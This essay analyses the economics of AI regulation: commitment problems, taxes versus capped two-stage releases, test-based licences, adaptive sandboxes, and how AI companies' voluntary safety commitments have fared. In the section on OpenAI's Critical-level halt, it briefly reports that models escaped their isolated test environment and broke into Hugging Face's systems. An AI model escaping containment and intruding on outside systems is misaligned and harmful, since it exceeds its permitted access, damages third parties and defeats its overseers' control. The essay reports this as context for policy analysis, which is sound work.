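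A regulator's promise about future revisions will reassure developers only if they expect the officials who must keep it to do so. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li 2026) models someone who offers a contract and may later be tempted to break it, when the other side can't see how strong the temptation is. Li finds that even a trustworthy party does no better than if everyone knew it to be the least trustworthy type, so the only measures that help are those that make the least trustworthy type more likely to keep its word. Applied to AI, this suggests that a sincere statement from the current head of an agency does little to reassure developers, because the next head may not honor it. A limit written into law does more because it constrains every head of the agency, although a later legislature could repeal it.

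A regulator that deals with many companies has another reason to keep its promises. In the model of Ekmekci and colleagues, a principal persuades a few low-cost agents at a time to reveal themselves by promising them good terms. If it breaks a promise to one, the others see this and stop revealing anything. This threat works only while the principal still has something to learn, so revelation has to be gradual. The rewards come early and fade, because the principal finds it easier to reward agents now than to promise rewards later. When the players are patient, the agents reveal either all of their private information or none of it.

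That model has very many agents, unlike the frontier AI industry. Once most developers have shown what they can do, the regulator has little to lose by breaking its promises. New generations of AI models may give it a reason to keep them, because each generation brings new information about costs that the regulator will want developers to share.

A regulator that promises not to use compliance data should make an exception for evidence of danger. If test results show that a model can help someone build a weapon, the regulator has to be free to act on them, even if this makes companies more cautious about what they report.

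## Rules that do not depend on the developer's type

A company hides how easily it can comply because the regulator would use that knowledge to write a stricter rule. The regulator could remove this motive by basing its decisions on evidence about the AI system rather than its beliefs about the company. The same test results would then lead to the same decision for Alder, Birch and Cedar. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several such schemes. Unlike most of the theory so far, these were written with AI in mind.

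### Why taxing the harm fails

Economists' usual remedy for harm to outsiders is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the damage it causes. The company then treats the damage as its own cost, so the regulator doesn't need to know how much the company cares about outsiders. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that the tax stops working when developers privately expect less harm than the regulator does.

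In the model, a developer can sell a new system to everyone immediately or try it on a limited group first. The more people use it in the first period, the more likely everyone is to learn how harmful it is before the second period. The developer and the regulator see the same evidence, but they start from different beliefs, and the regulator can't observe the developer's beliefs.

This simplified example uses invented numbers. In a country of one million people, each person would pay $10 per period to use the system. The system is either harmless or does $100 of damage to outsiders per user per period. The regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that it is harmful, and the developer thinks 5%. If a share s of the population uses it in the first period, the chance of learning whether it is harmful is √s, so a test on 1% of people has a 10% chance of finding out.

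By the regulator's estimate, each first-period user costs society $30, which is $40 of expected damage minus the $10 benefit. Learning the truth is worth $6 per person, because there is a 60% chance that the system is harmless and everyone can gain $10 from it in the second period. The value of a test, per person in the country, is therefore

6√s − 30s

This is highest at s = 0.01. The regulator wants a test on 10,000 people, and wider release only if the test shows that the system is harmless.

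Suppose the government taxes whatever damage occurs. A developer that shared the regulator's belief would expect to pay $40 per user and choose the test the regulator wants. The optimistic developer expects to pay only $5 per user and earn $10, so it sells to everyone at once.

The tax can fail even if both sides agree about the risk, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the tax can't exceed the developer's revenue, which is $10 per user. A developer that thinks the chance of harm is 40% then expects to pay only $4 per user in tax. It expects a profit of $6 per user, so it also sells to everyone.

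The government could instead charge $40 per user in advance, based on its own estimate of the damage. This prevents an immediate full release, but the optimistic developer is more confident than the regulator that the test will go well, so it values the test more. It maximises 9.5√s − 30s and tests on 2.5% of the population, more than twice as many people as it should. A tax of $57.50 would reduce this to 1%, but a developer that shared the regulator's belief would then test on only 0.4%. The right tax depends on the developer's belief, which the regulator can't learn by asking, because a developer would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the best flat tax per user gets the size of the test right only on average.

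### Limit the test, then decide

The solution has two stages. The regulator first either allows full release or caps the number of people who may use the system, at 10,000 in the illustration. After seeing the evidence, it either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

In the model, every developer wants a bigger test than the regulator does, because none is more pessimistic than the regulator and none bears the whole harm. A cap is therefore enough to make every developer test on exactly 10,000 people, whatever it believes. In the second stage, the regulator relies on its own reading of the public evidence, and any developer will sell if allowed to, so the regulator never has to estimate the developer's belief. Unlike with menus of compliance routes, the regulator also doesn't have to make promises, because in the second stage it does what it then thinks best.

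A tax could have the same effect as requiring developers to test on exactly 10,000 people if it took all the revenue of any developer that tested on a different number. Such a tax is a limit enforced by a financial penalty. Guerreiro and colleagues also stress that the test produces information that neither the regulator nor the developer had before, rather than sorting developers by type.

The scheme lets a regulator act on its own beliefs without knowing the developer's, so it reaches the social optimum only as the regulator's beliefs define it. If the regulator is right that the chance of harm is 40%, the two-stage rule is worth $0.30 per person, while releasing the system immediately and withdrawing it if it proves harmful would cost $24 per person. If Cedar, the company that thinks catastrophe very unlikely, is right that the chance is 5%, immediate release is worth $14.50 per person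 and the two-stage rule only about $1, so the rule gives up about $13.50.

The second stage also requires that a release can be reversed. If it can't, Guerreiro and colleagues' rule becomes a single decision: the regulator allows a system only if it expects the benefits to exceed the harm. This matters for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

### Making providers bet on their own tests

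Singh and colleagues' scheme uses an entry fee, licences and test results to make it unprofitable to enter the market with a non-compliant model.

An ordinary pass-or-fail test may not achieve this. Suppose the fee is $15 million and a provider that passes can earn $250 million. If a bad model has a 10% chance of passing by luck, its provider can expect to earn $25 million on average, which is more than the fee, so providers with bad models will enter. They stay out only if that chance is at most 6%, the fee divided by the potential earnings. A larger market therefore requires a stricter test, even if a bad model would do no more harm there.

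Singh and colleagues also describe a licence that works like a series of bets. It starts at the value of the fee, C, and each test question multiplies it by

1 + λ(h − τ)

Here h is the model's score on the question, τ is the average score the rule requires, and λ is a stake the provider chooses. The licence can't grow beyond R.

Suppose the rule requires more than 90% correct answers and the provider chooses a stake of 0.5. A correct answer then multiplies the licence's value by 1.05, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.55. If the model is right exactly 90% of the time, the multiplier averages 1, so the provider can't expect to gain. If the model is right 85% of the time, the licence loses an average of 2.5% of its value per question. At 96%, the licence gains an average of about 3% per question and will typically grow from $15 million to $250 million after about 120 questions. No stake can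 make the bet profitable for a non-compliant model. The regulator sees only the answers, and providers use what they privately know about their models to decide whether to enter.

But a provider may be wrong about its own AI model. An overconfident provider will pay the fee and enter, as the optimistic developer would in Guerreiro and colleagues' model. Its licence will then probably shrink, which limits its earnings but doesn't remove the AI model from the market.

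Providers can often pass a checklist by mixing models that would each fail it, so Singh and colleagues suggest that a regulator could replace the checklist with a weighted average of the scores. In the earlier example, two models each failed one of two tests. If the rule instead limited each model's average error rate across the two tests to 10%, a provider would gain nothing by mixing them. But each model would then pass by itself despite a 14% error rate on one test, which the checklist was meant to forbid. An average could therefore be a poor choice for dangerous capabilities, where one bad result may be enough to cause a disaster.

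In one experiment, Singh and colleagues tested a rule that forbids image classifiers from relying on misleading clues. They trained two models to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water. The ordinary model often judged by the background. The second model, trained to do well on the group of pictures it classified worst, relied on the background less. With a fee of 15 and a maximum of 250, the second model's licence grew to the maximum, while the ordinary model's never recovered the fee. Most of the difference came from hard pictures, such as waterbirds on land.

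Another experiment simulated a fairness rule that allowed a gap of up to 0.6 between the rates at which a model gave two groups a positive prediction. Because the regulator's measure tends to overstate the gap, some providers with a true gap of 0.5 could stay out even though they complied, while those at 0.45 entered.

These experiments test whether the licences reward the right models. They don't show how companies would behave, because no company chose whether to enter. In the bird experiment, the regulator also used the ordinary model to define non-compliance, and a real regulator will rarely have such a benchmark. Singh and colleagues assume that providers care only about expected profit, but an AI developer might enter at a loss to keep up with competitors.

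### A limit that moves with the regulator's knowledge

Developers usually keep learning about a technology as they scale it up, and the regulator may not know how much they have learned. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024, substantially revised November 2025), Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a rule that works well in the worst case, whatever the developer learns and however willing it is to take risks. They assume only that the developer is at least as willing to take risks as the regulator and knows at least as much.

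One such rule is an adaptive sandbox. A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting in which companies try out new products. In an adaptive sandbox, the developer can develop the technology up to a limit without paying any tax, but cannot go beyond it. The regulator sets the limit at the point where it would stop if it were developing the technology itself with only the information it has, and loosens or tightens the limit as its own evidence changes.

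Setting a limit on development and letting the developer stop earlier guarantees the regulator at least as good a result as controlling development directly. If the developer reaches the limit, the result is the same. If it stops earlier, it has probably learned something worrying, and the regulator, which is more cautious, would also have wanted to stop had it known. A tax that rose with each step could undermine this inference, because the developer might stop to save money.

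The hard limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose a developer will continue as long as it is 80% sure that the technology is safe, while the regulator would want to be 95% sure. If there are no accidents, the developer's confidence may rise from 80% to 85% and then 90%. The developer never sees a reason to stop, although the regulator would have stopped at every point. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that without a robust rule, this kind of learning can lead to extremely bad results even when the two differ only slightly in their attitudes to risk. They think it is likely wherever the harm would come as a rare disaster, because the developer sees only good news until the disaster happens.

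Unlike in veto bargaining, developers also gain nothing by holding out for a softer rule. A developer that stops early gives the regulator reason to think that stopping was right, so the regulator does not want to loosen the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that every other rule with the same worst-case guarantee, across everything the developer might know or want, requires a commitment from the regulator.

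The drawback is that a developer with strong private reasons for confidence must stop at the same limit as one that is only mildly hopeful. The regulator can relax the limit for the more confident developer only if it obtains the evidence itself. An earlier version of the paper concludes that it is therefore important for the regulator to have experts on its own staff.

### What happens if developers game the evidence

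| Scheme | What the regulator must observe | What power it needs | What happens if developers game the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | The number of users and the results of the limited release | To cap the number of users and order withdrawal | It approves harmful systems |
| Singh and colleagues | Scores on tests that resemble real use | To charge a fee and limit earnings | Entering becomes profitable for bad models |
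| Koh and Sanguanmoo | How far the developer has gone, and independent evidence of risk | To halt development or release at the limit | It loosens the limit too early |

The regulator needs a lot of power in all three schemes, but the information it needs differs. In Guerreiro and colleagues' scheme and in Koh and Sanguanmoo's, it has to estimate the benefits and harms of a technology. In Singh and colleagues', it needs only a required score, which the scheme doesn't specify, so how strict to make the rule is still a separate decision.

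The two-stage rule tolerates only a little cheating. In the illustration, suppose that when a test gives a clear result, a harmful system has a chance g of looking harmless. After a good result, the chance that the system is harmful is

0.4g / (0.6 + 0.4g)

Release is worthwhile only if this probability is below 10%, because the system offers $10 of benefit against $100 of possible damage. That requires g to be below one in six. If g is higher, the regulator shouldn't allow a full release even after a perfect result, so the test is worthless.

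A regulator could estimate g from the quality of the test alone if every developer were equally willing and able to cheat. But a company that cares less about safety may be more willing to choose undemanding test users or train its model to do well on the test and nothing else. The regulator would then have to know the company's type to interpret the results. Independent testers and surprise questions reduce this problem. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's scheme, a regulator that distrusts all the evidence can fall back on a fixed limit. Nobody can loosen that limit by gaming a test, but the regulator gives up whatever it could have learned from the evidence.

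Someone also has to produce evidence of whether a product is harmful. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) studies a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating whether it is harmful. The regulator can investigate only after the product is on the market. It can fine the firm if it has proof of harm, or try to ban the product without proof.

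They find that if the rules lead the regulator to make efficient decisions, the firm has no reason to investigate how harmful its product is. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so the firm's findings could only lead to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless someone shows how harmful it is, but the fines are then so high that a firm that proves its case earns nothing. The regulator can get the firm to investigate only by accepting that some of its own decisions will be worse, for instance by keeping fines low enough for an honest firm to make a profit.

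Guerreiro and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that using a system reveals its harm to everyone. This assumption is plausible for fraud or misinformation, which many users will encounter. A trial with 10,000 ordinary people would probably reveal much less about whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, so somebody would have to test for that deliberately.

### Developers can still refuse the scheme itself

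These rules make a developer's type unimportant only once they bind the developer. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a developer that declines to take part can't develop the technology at all. Since the sandbox charges nothing, taking part is never worse than declining. But a real developer compares the sandbox with current law, under which it may be free to release what it likes. These schemes rely on a power to block releases, which a legislature in the United States would first have to create, and developers could fight that as they can any other standard.

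Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* counts 31 national sandboxes for AI and says they generally offer companies limited waivers or protection from enforcement. Companies join because the ordinary rules are stricter. In the economic models, however, a "sandbox" is a limit that companies can't escape. Experience with real sandboxes is therefore a poor guide to how a compulsory one would work, and there isn't much evidence even about the voluntary kind. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, reviews a decade of sandboxes in finance and concludes that they seem to benefit participating companies, but that nobody has shown whether they benefit anyone else.

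In the illustration, a developer that cares only about profit earns $20 per person over the two periods without a rule. Under the two-stage rule, the optimistic developer expects about $1.05, with $0.10 from the test and $0.95 from the small chance of selling to everyone later. It would lose about 95% of its expected revenue, so it has a strong reason to fight the rule.

A milder rule would let the developer sell to everyone immediately but require it to withdraw the system if the system proves harmful. The optimistic developer expects to earn $19.50 under this rule, because it thinks it will almost certainly be allowed to continue. A developer that shares the regulator's belief expects $16, and one that already knows its system is harmful expects $10. Companies like Cedar, which object because they think the danger is small, can therefore accept a rule that depends on evidence most easily.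 If a company says publicly that the risk is negligible but still fights the milder rule, the regulator has some reason to doubt its sincerity, although the company may just not trust officials to judge the evidence fairly.

The regulator would much prefer the two-stage rule. By its own estimate, having no rule costs society $60 per person, the milder rule costs $24, and the two-stage rule brings a gain of $0.30. If the milder rule is certain to pass, and failure would mean no rule at all, the regulator should propose the two-stage rule only if

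0.3q − 60(1 − q) > −24

where q is the chance that it passes. This means that q must be above about 0.6. To estimate q, the regulator has to judge how hard the developers would fight, which again depends on their types.

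## Whether AI companies' voluntary commitments fit the models

A regulator can judge how hard a developer would fight a rule by looking at what the developer has promised and whether it kept those promises. AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023, long enough to compare their record with the theory.

The theory offers four explanations for a voluntary promise. If careful and careless companies make the same promise (pooling), nearly all of them should sign, the wording should be vague, and a signature should reveal little about what a company does next. If the promise distinguishes careful companies from careless ones (separating), only a few should make it, and it should burden a careless company more than the good impression would benefit it. If companies make promises to pre-empt a law, they should do so when a law looks likely, oppose any law that goes further, and relax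 their efforts once the threat has passed. If a company wants to bind its rivals, it should take burdensome measures itself and support a strict law.

Many facts fit more than one reading, so the most useful evidence is the position a company takes on a particular bill.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. A law seemed possible when the first seven signed. Sam Altman had told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models, and the EU was negotiating its AI Act.

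The signatories made eight commitments. They would test their models for dangers such as help with weapons, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward outsiders for reporting flaws. They would also label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems.

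Very few of these commitments constrained any company on the day it signed. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and its competitors. The September text covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Some commitments were so broad that a company could hardly break them, such as the one "generally" to advance privacy and protect children.

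### How well the signatories kept their word

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the wording of the eight commitments. The commitment on model weights, for instance, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required. Two of the four researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and all four settled the rest together.

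The average score was 53%.

| Signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Adobe 50%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

(The paper prints 36.7% for Adobe, but its averages work only if Adobe scored 50%.)

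The results also varied widely between commitments:

- **Labelling AI-generated content:** 92%. Half the companies made no audio or image models and so got these points automatically. The other half averaged 84%.
- **Sharing information:** 53%, averaging the four indicators. All 16 companies belonged to a forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had an agreement that gave the government access to their models.
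- **Rewarding outside reports of flaws:** 34%. Eight companies scored zero.
- **Protecting model weights:** 17%. Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.
- **Testing for dangers:** only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk the text listed.
- **Public reporting:** every company described what its models could do, and all but Apple described uses to avoid.
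- **Research on risks to society:** only Google and Inflection showed that they had given real power to their trust and safety teams.
- **Major social problems:** no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof that they complied, and a company that guards its model weights well has good reason to keep the details secret. In other respects the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also couldn't tell whether any company had behaved differently because of its promise.

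The spread from 13% to 83% is still what we would expect from a pooled promise, meaning one that different types of developer all make. Sixteen companies accepted the same text, and an outsider couldn't have predicted from the signatures which of them would do most of what they had promised.

The scores, which run from OpenAI at the top to Apple at the bottom, may reflect a company's size and business more than how careful it is, so a regulator couldn't rely on them as the missing signal. The six highest scorers are the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety practices. They are large companies that build advanced models and have staff to write about them. A low scorer such as Palantir may have had fewer models to protect. The scores also don't match the companies' attitudes to legislation. OpenAI, Google and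 Meta opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic, which scored three points below OpenAI, leaned in its favour.

### Seoul, and what happened when the threat of law receded

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a more specific promise. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, saying which risks it would consider intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below the thresholds it had set, it would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories included xAI and Mistral, which had not signed the White House text, as well as Samsung, the Chinese company Zhipu AI and G42 from the United Arab Emirates.

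Each company chose its own thresholds for stopping development, so a careless company could sign and set them where they would never matter, even though the promise to stop sounds far more costly than anything in the White House text. The deadline was the part outsiders could check. Several companies published frameworks in the last weeks before the Paris summit, xAI published only a draft, and others missed the deadline.

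By then the threat of American law had receded. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and Trump had revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. A company that had made promises only to avoid an American law could have dropped them at that point. The White House commitments stayed in place, but no one was checking compliance, so keeping them put no burden on the companies. The compliance study doesn't cover the period after the revocation, because its evidence stops three weeks before Trump took office. Meta and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, which is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid an American law.

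Pre-emption isn't ruled out, because the threat of regulation had partly moved to the EU, which was drafting its Code of Practice that winter, and to New York and California, which passed bills later in 2025. Companies then loosened the conditions in their frameworks but kept the frameworks.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul AI summit. It promised that if a model reached a certain capability level, the company would put stricter safeguards in place before proceeding. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind.

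For a few months, Anthropic's promise was the closest thing in the industry to a separating signal, because no other leading developer had promised anything like it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then adopted broadly similar frameworks, as Anthropic had hoped. That may have been good for safety, but it made the promise less informative about Anthropic.

Anthropic could also rewrite the promise, which weakened it as a signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause would cost a company $1 billion, that there is a 10% chance the policy will ever require one, and that looking careful is worth $50 million. A company that intends to keep the promise expects to lose $100 million, more than the $50 million it gains, so it will make the promise only if it values the pause for its own sake. A company that intends to rewrite the policy risks only the backlash, so it will make the promise too unless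 the backlash would cost more than $500 million. A revisable promise may therefore cost a sincere company more than an insincere one, which makes it a poor signal.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions in less than three years. Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. Anthropic explained that the risks at that level didn't call for such protection. This may well be right, but a company that wanted to make an approaching deadline easier to meet would have made the same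 change.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower studies didn't show that it was high either. Second, the political climate had become "anti-regulatory". Third, one company on its own might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible".

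Competition is more prominent in the policy itself. Anthropic argues there that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It has also made promises that depend on rivals:

- If it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
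- If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed theirs, and delay if it has to.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but it won't necessarily delay.

In a close race where one rival is careless, neither of the first two promises applies. That is also when keeping a promise to pause would put a company at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic would decide for itself whether the conditions held, and it admits it will often lack the information to be sure. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

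Parts of the new policy are stricter than the old one. Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months and submit some of them to outside reviewers, who may publish their disagreements. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee it, can request an outside review and must approve the reviewer. Outsiders can check these measures more easily than a promise to pause, but the measures don't stop a release.

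SB 53 may have encouraged Anthropic to separate its plans from its hopes. The law made published frameworks enforceable, which gave large developers a reason to keep ambitious goals out of them. Anthropic now uses a separate framework to comply with such laws. It doesn't cite enforceability as a reason for rewriting its voluntary policy, so the connection is a guess.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Karnofsky (2026), writing in a personal capacity on the day of the change, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy had always allowed for revision if other developers made no similar commitments. Karnofsky also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it could not back out. One commenter on the LessWrong copy recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as binding on more than a dozen occasions. If so, the company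 got some of the credit for a binding promise while keeping the right to withdraw it.

The backlash also fell on other AI companies. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, describes observers who concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. This is a problem for the theory of tied hands, in which the company that breaks a promise bears the penalty. If part of the penalty falls on its rivals' credibility, the company loses less by breaking a promise, and the next company to make one will find it harder to convince anybody.

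### Changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its safeguards depend on what its rivals did. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

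Google DeepMind similarly presented the safeguards in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, and the head of Anthropic had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

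By February 2026, the safety policies of all three companies took competition into account. Anthropic was the last to add this, and it probably got the most criticism because it had promised the most.

OpenAI retained one commitment that looks more absolute. If a model reaches what the company calls a Critical level of capability, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached that level in hacking. A few weeks earlier, during internal tests, OpenAI's models had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

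OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It described "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety.

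OpenAI only partly carried out the halt that the framework called for. It stopped many Astra workloads but continued some training and testing under the new security requirements. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether those requirements counted as adequate safeguards, which OpenAI itself judged. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release.

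OpenAI gave something up by pausing, but the pause is weak evidence of the company's type, because a company that cared only about lawsuits and its own network would also stop to repair the hole after its models had attacked an outsider. There were also signs that OpenAI cared less about harm to others. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July. OpenAI disputes the report.

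OpenAI's decision in November to let in outside assessors is more informative. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will examine the company's models and safeguards from inside, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. A company with something to hide should have more to lose from this than an honest one, as a separating signal requires. How much it has to lose depends on how freely the assessors can publish unfavourable findings.

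### A change of type or a change of incentives?

The running example can help test Thomas's view that competition forced Anthropic to act as it did. Suppose a company loses business worth k·x to less careful rivals when it adopts strictness x alone. It then adopts strictness v − k, where v is the strictness it would prefer if a rule bound everyone.

If a moderate developer has v = 0.45 and k rises from 0.1 to 0.3 because the race has become closer, its own standard drops from 0.35 to 0.15. A second developer that starts with the same values has the same drop if it starts to care less, so that its v falls from 0.45 to 0.25 while k stays at 0.1. An outsider sees both companies weaken their policies by the same amount.

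The two developers differ in the law they would accept. The first will still accept a rule of up to 0.9 that binds everyone, because its ideal point hasn't moved, while the second will now accept only up to 0.5. A company whose type has changed should therefore want a weaker law as well as a weaker promise.

By this test, the evidence favours a change in Anthropic's incentives. When it weakened its own promise, it kept a demanding list of measures for the industry, and it wants third parties to judge whether each developer's safety case is good enough. That would go well beyond SB 53, which Anthropic had already endorsed. Two months later it withheld Mythos from general release, which a company that had stopped caring about safety would have been less likely to do.

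This evidence has limits. A developer risks little by recommending a strict rule when the political climate makes one unlikely, as Anthropic believed it did in February 2026. Dropping the promise is also weak evidence of a developer's type, because either type would probably do so under heavy competition. Suppose a regulator thinks a company is equally likely to be moderate or extreme. If a moderate developer would drop the promise 80% of the time under heavy competition and an extreme one 95% of the time, seeing the company drop it should lower the regulator's estimate that the company is moderate from 50% to about 46%.

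The regulator doesn't need to tell the two developers apart to decide whether it can rely on voluntary promises, because both ended up at 0.15. But when it decides how strict a law to propose, treating the first developer like the second would mean asking for 0.5 when 0.9 would have passed.

### How the predictions did

| Reading | Prediction | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled promise | Nearly everyone signs a vague text | Supported | Sixteen companies signed in 2023–24 and 16 at Seoul, though the Seoul text was more specific |
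| Pooled promise | Signing reveals little about later conduct | Supported | Signatories of the same text scored from 13% to 83% |
| Separating signal | Only a few companies make the promise | Supported, but briefly | Rivals copied Anthropic's framework within months |
| Separating signal | A careless company couldn't afford it | Contradicted for frameworks | Companies can rewrite their frameworks |
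| Pre-emption | Promises appear when a law looks likely | Supported, weakly | 2023 and 2026 fit; early 2025 fits only because of Europe |
| Pre-emption | Signatories oppose stricter laws | Supported for OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2024; contradicted for OpenAI in 2026 | Their positions on SB 1047, and OpenAI's later request for mandatory rules |
| Pre-emption | Promises prevent or weaken a law | Untestable | Nobody knows what would have passed without them |
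| Binding rivals | Costly measures come with support for a strict law | Supported for Anthropic, and for OpenAI since September 2026; contradicted for Meta | SB 53, OpenAI's request to Congress, and Meta's opposition to SB 1047 |
| Binding rivals | The law would hurt rivals more | Untestable | Companies don't publish what compliance costs them |

The pooled promise fits the commitments best, but it was also the easiest reading to satisfy. A government that wants many signatures will tend to write a text that every company can sign, whatever the companies' motives.

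No single reading fits OpenAI throughout, because it opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but asked for mandatory national rules in September 2026. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that voluntary commitments were no longer enough, and endorsed four California bills, some of which the company had previously declined to support. OpenAI endorsed the bills after the legislature had passed them, so it risked less than it would have by supporting them from the start, but Newsom could still have vetoed them.

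OpenAI asked Congress for a federal law, so it was probably no longer trying to prevent regulation, although existing state laws had given it another reason to want one. It isn't clear that OpenAI wanted to burden its rivals either, since it asked Congress to exempt startups and small developers. But a law limited to a few leading companies could still hurt some of them more than OpenAI.

### Other reasons to make a promise

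If a company makes promises only to impress customers and staff, without considering regulators, it should do most where people can see the results. The White House scores fit this well. Every company described its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them, while most gave no public evidence of protecting model weights. But the scores count only public evidence, so they would look much the same even if companies had protected their weights perfectly.

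The effect on staff is easier to believe. Anthropic says its policy made safeguards a requirement for launching a model, which pushed a growing organisation to develop them faster. Employees who had joined partly because of the promise to pause could also make trouble for managers who broke it. But pressure from staff didn't prevent the change in February 2026, so either it was weaker than the pressure from competitors or the staff accepted the company's reasons.

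Coordination explains more. If each company would be careful provided that the others were, promises should arrive in groups and depend on what rivals do. Companies did sign in groups, although governments had arranged the signings, and all three leading developers now have conditions about rivals in their frameworks. OpenAI had already called for shared safety principles in *AI progress and recommendations*. In November 2026, it went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that developers should have to show that their safeguards work before they pass each of a series of capability limits. OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone loses ground, but it did not specify the first limit or how a company would pass the check.

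Coordination is hard to tell apart from an attempt to bind rivals, because in both cases a company wants the same rule for everyone. The difference is whether the company expects to gain on its rivals or only to avoid falling behind them, and a regulator would need to see internal forecasts to know which. Coordination without a law also cannot bind every company. Thomas notes that xAI was the one major developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, and that the Forum has no power to make anyone join or obey. Thomas proposes that Congress give the Forum that power under government supervision, much as US brokers must belong to a body that polices them.

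The remaining explanation is that the companies mean what they say. OpenAI attributes its new support for regulation to a jump in what its models can do. In the earlier formula for a developer's ideal point, this is a rise in h, the harm that a strict rule would prevent. The timing fits, since the request came three weeks after the training pause. But it also came seven weeks after members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act and while the company was under scrutiny for the break-in, so a cynical explanation fits equally well. Anthropic's conduct fits the sincere explanation less easily, because it withdrew its promise to pause while warning that the risks were growing. It could still have been sincere if it believed that pausing alone would do no good.

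Promises that are easy to keep would give a clearer test of sincerity. Six companies have pledged to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Hiring an auditor doesn't delay releases or give rivals a lead, so a company that misses the deadline won't be able to blame the competition.
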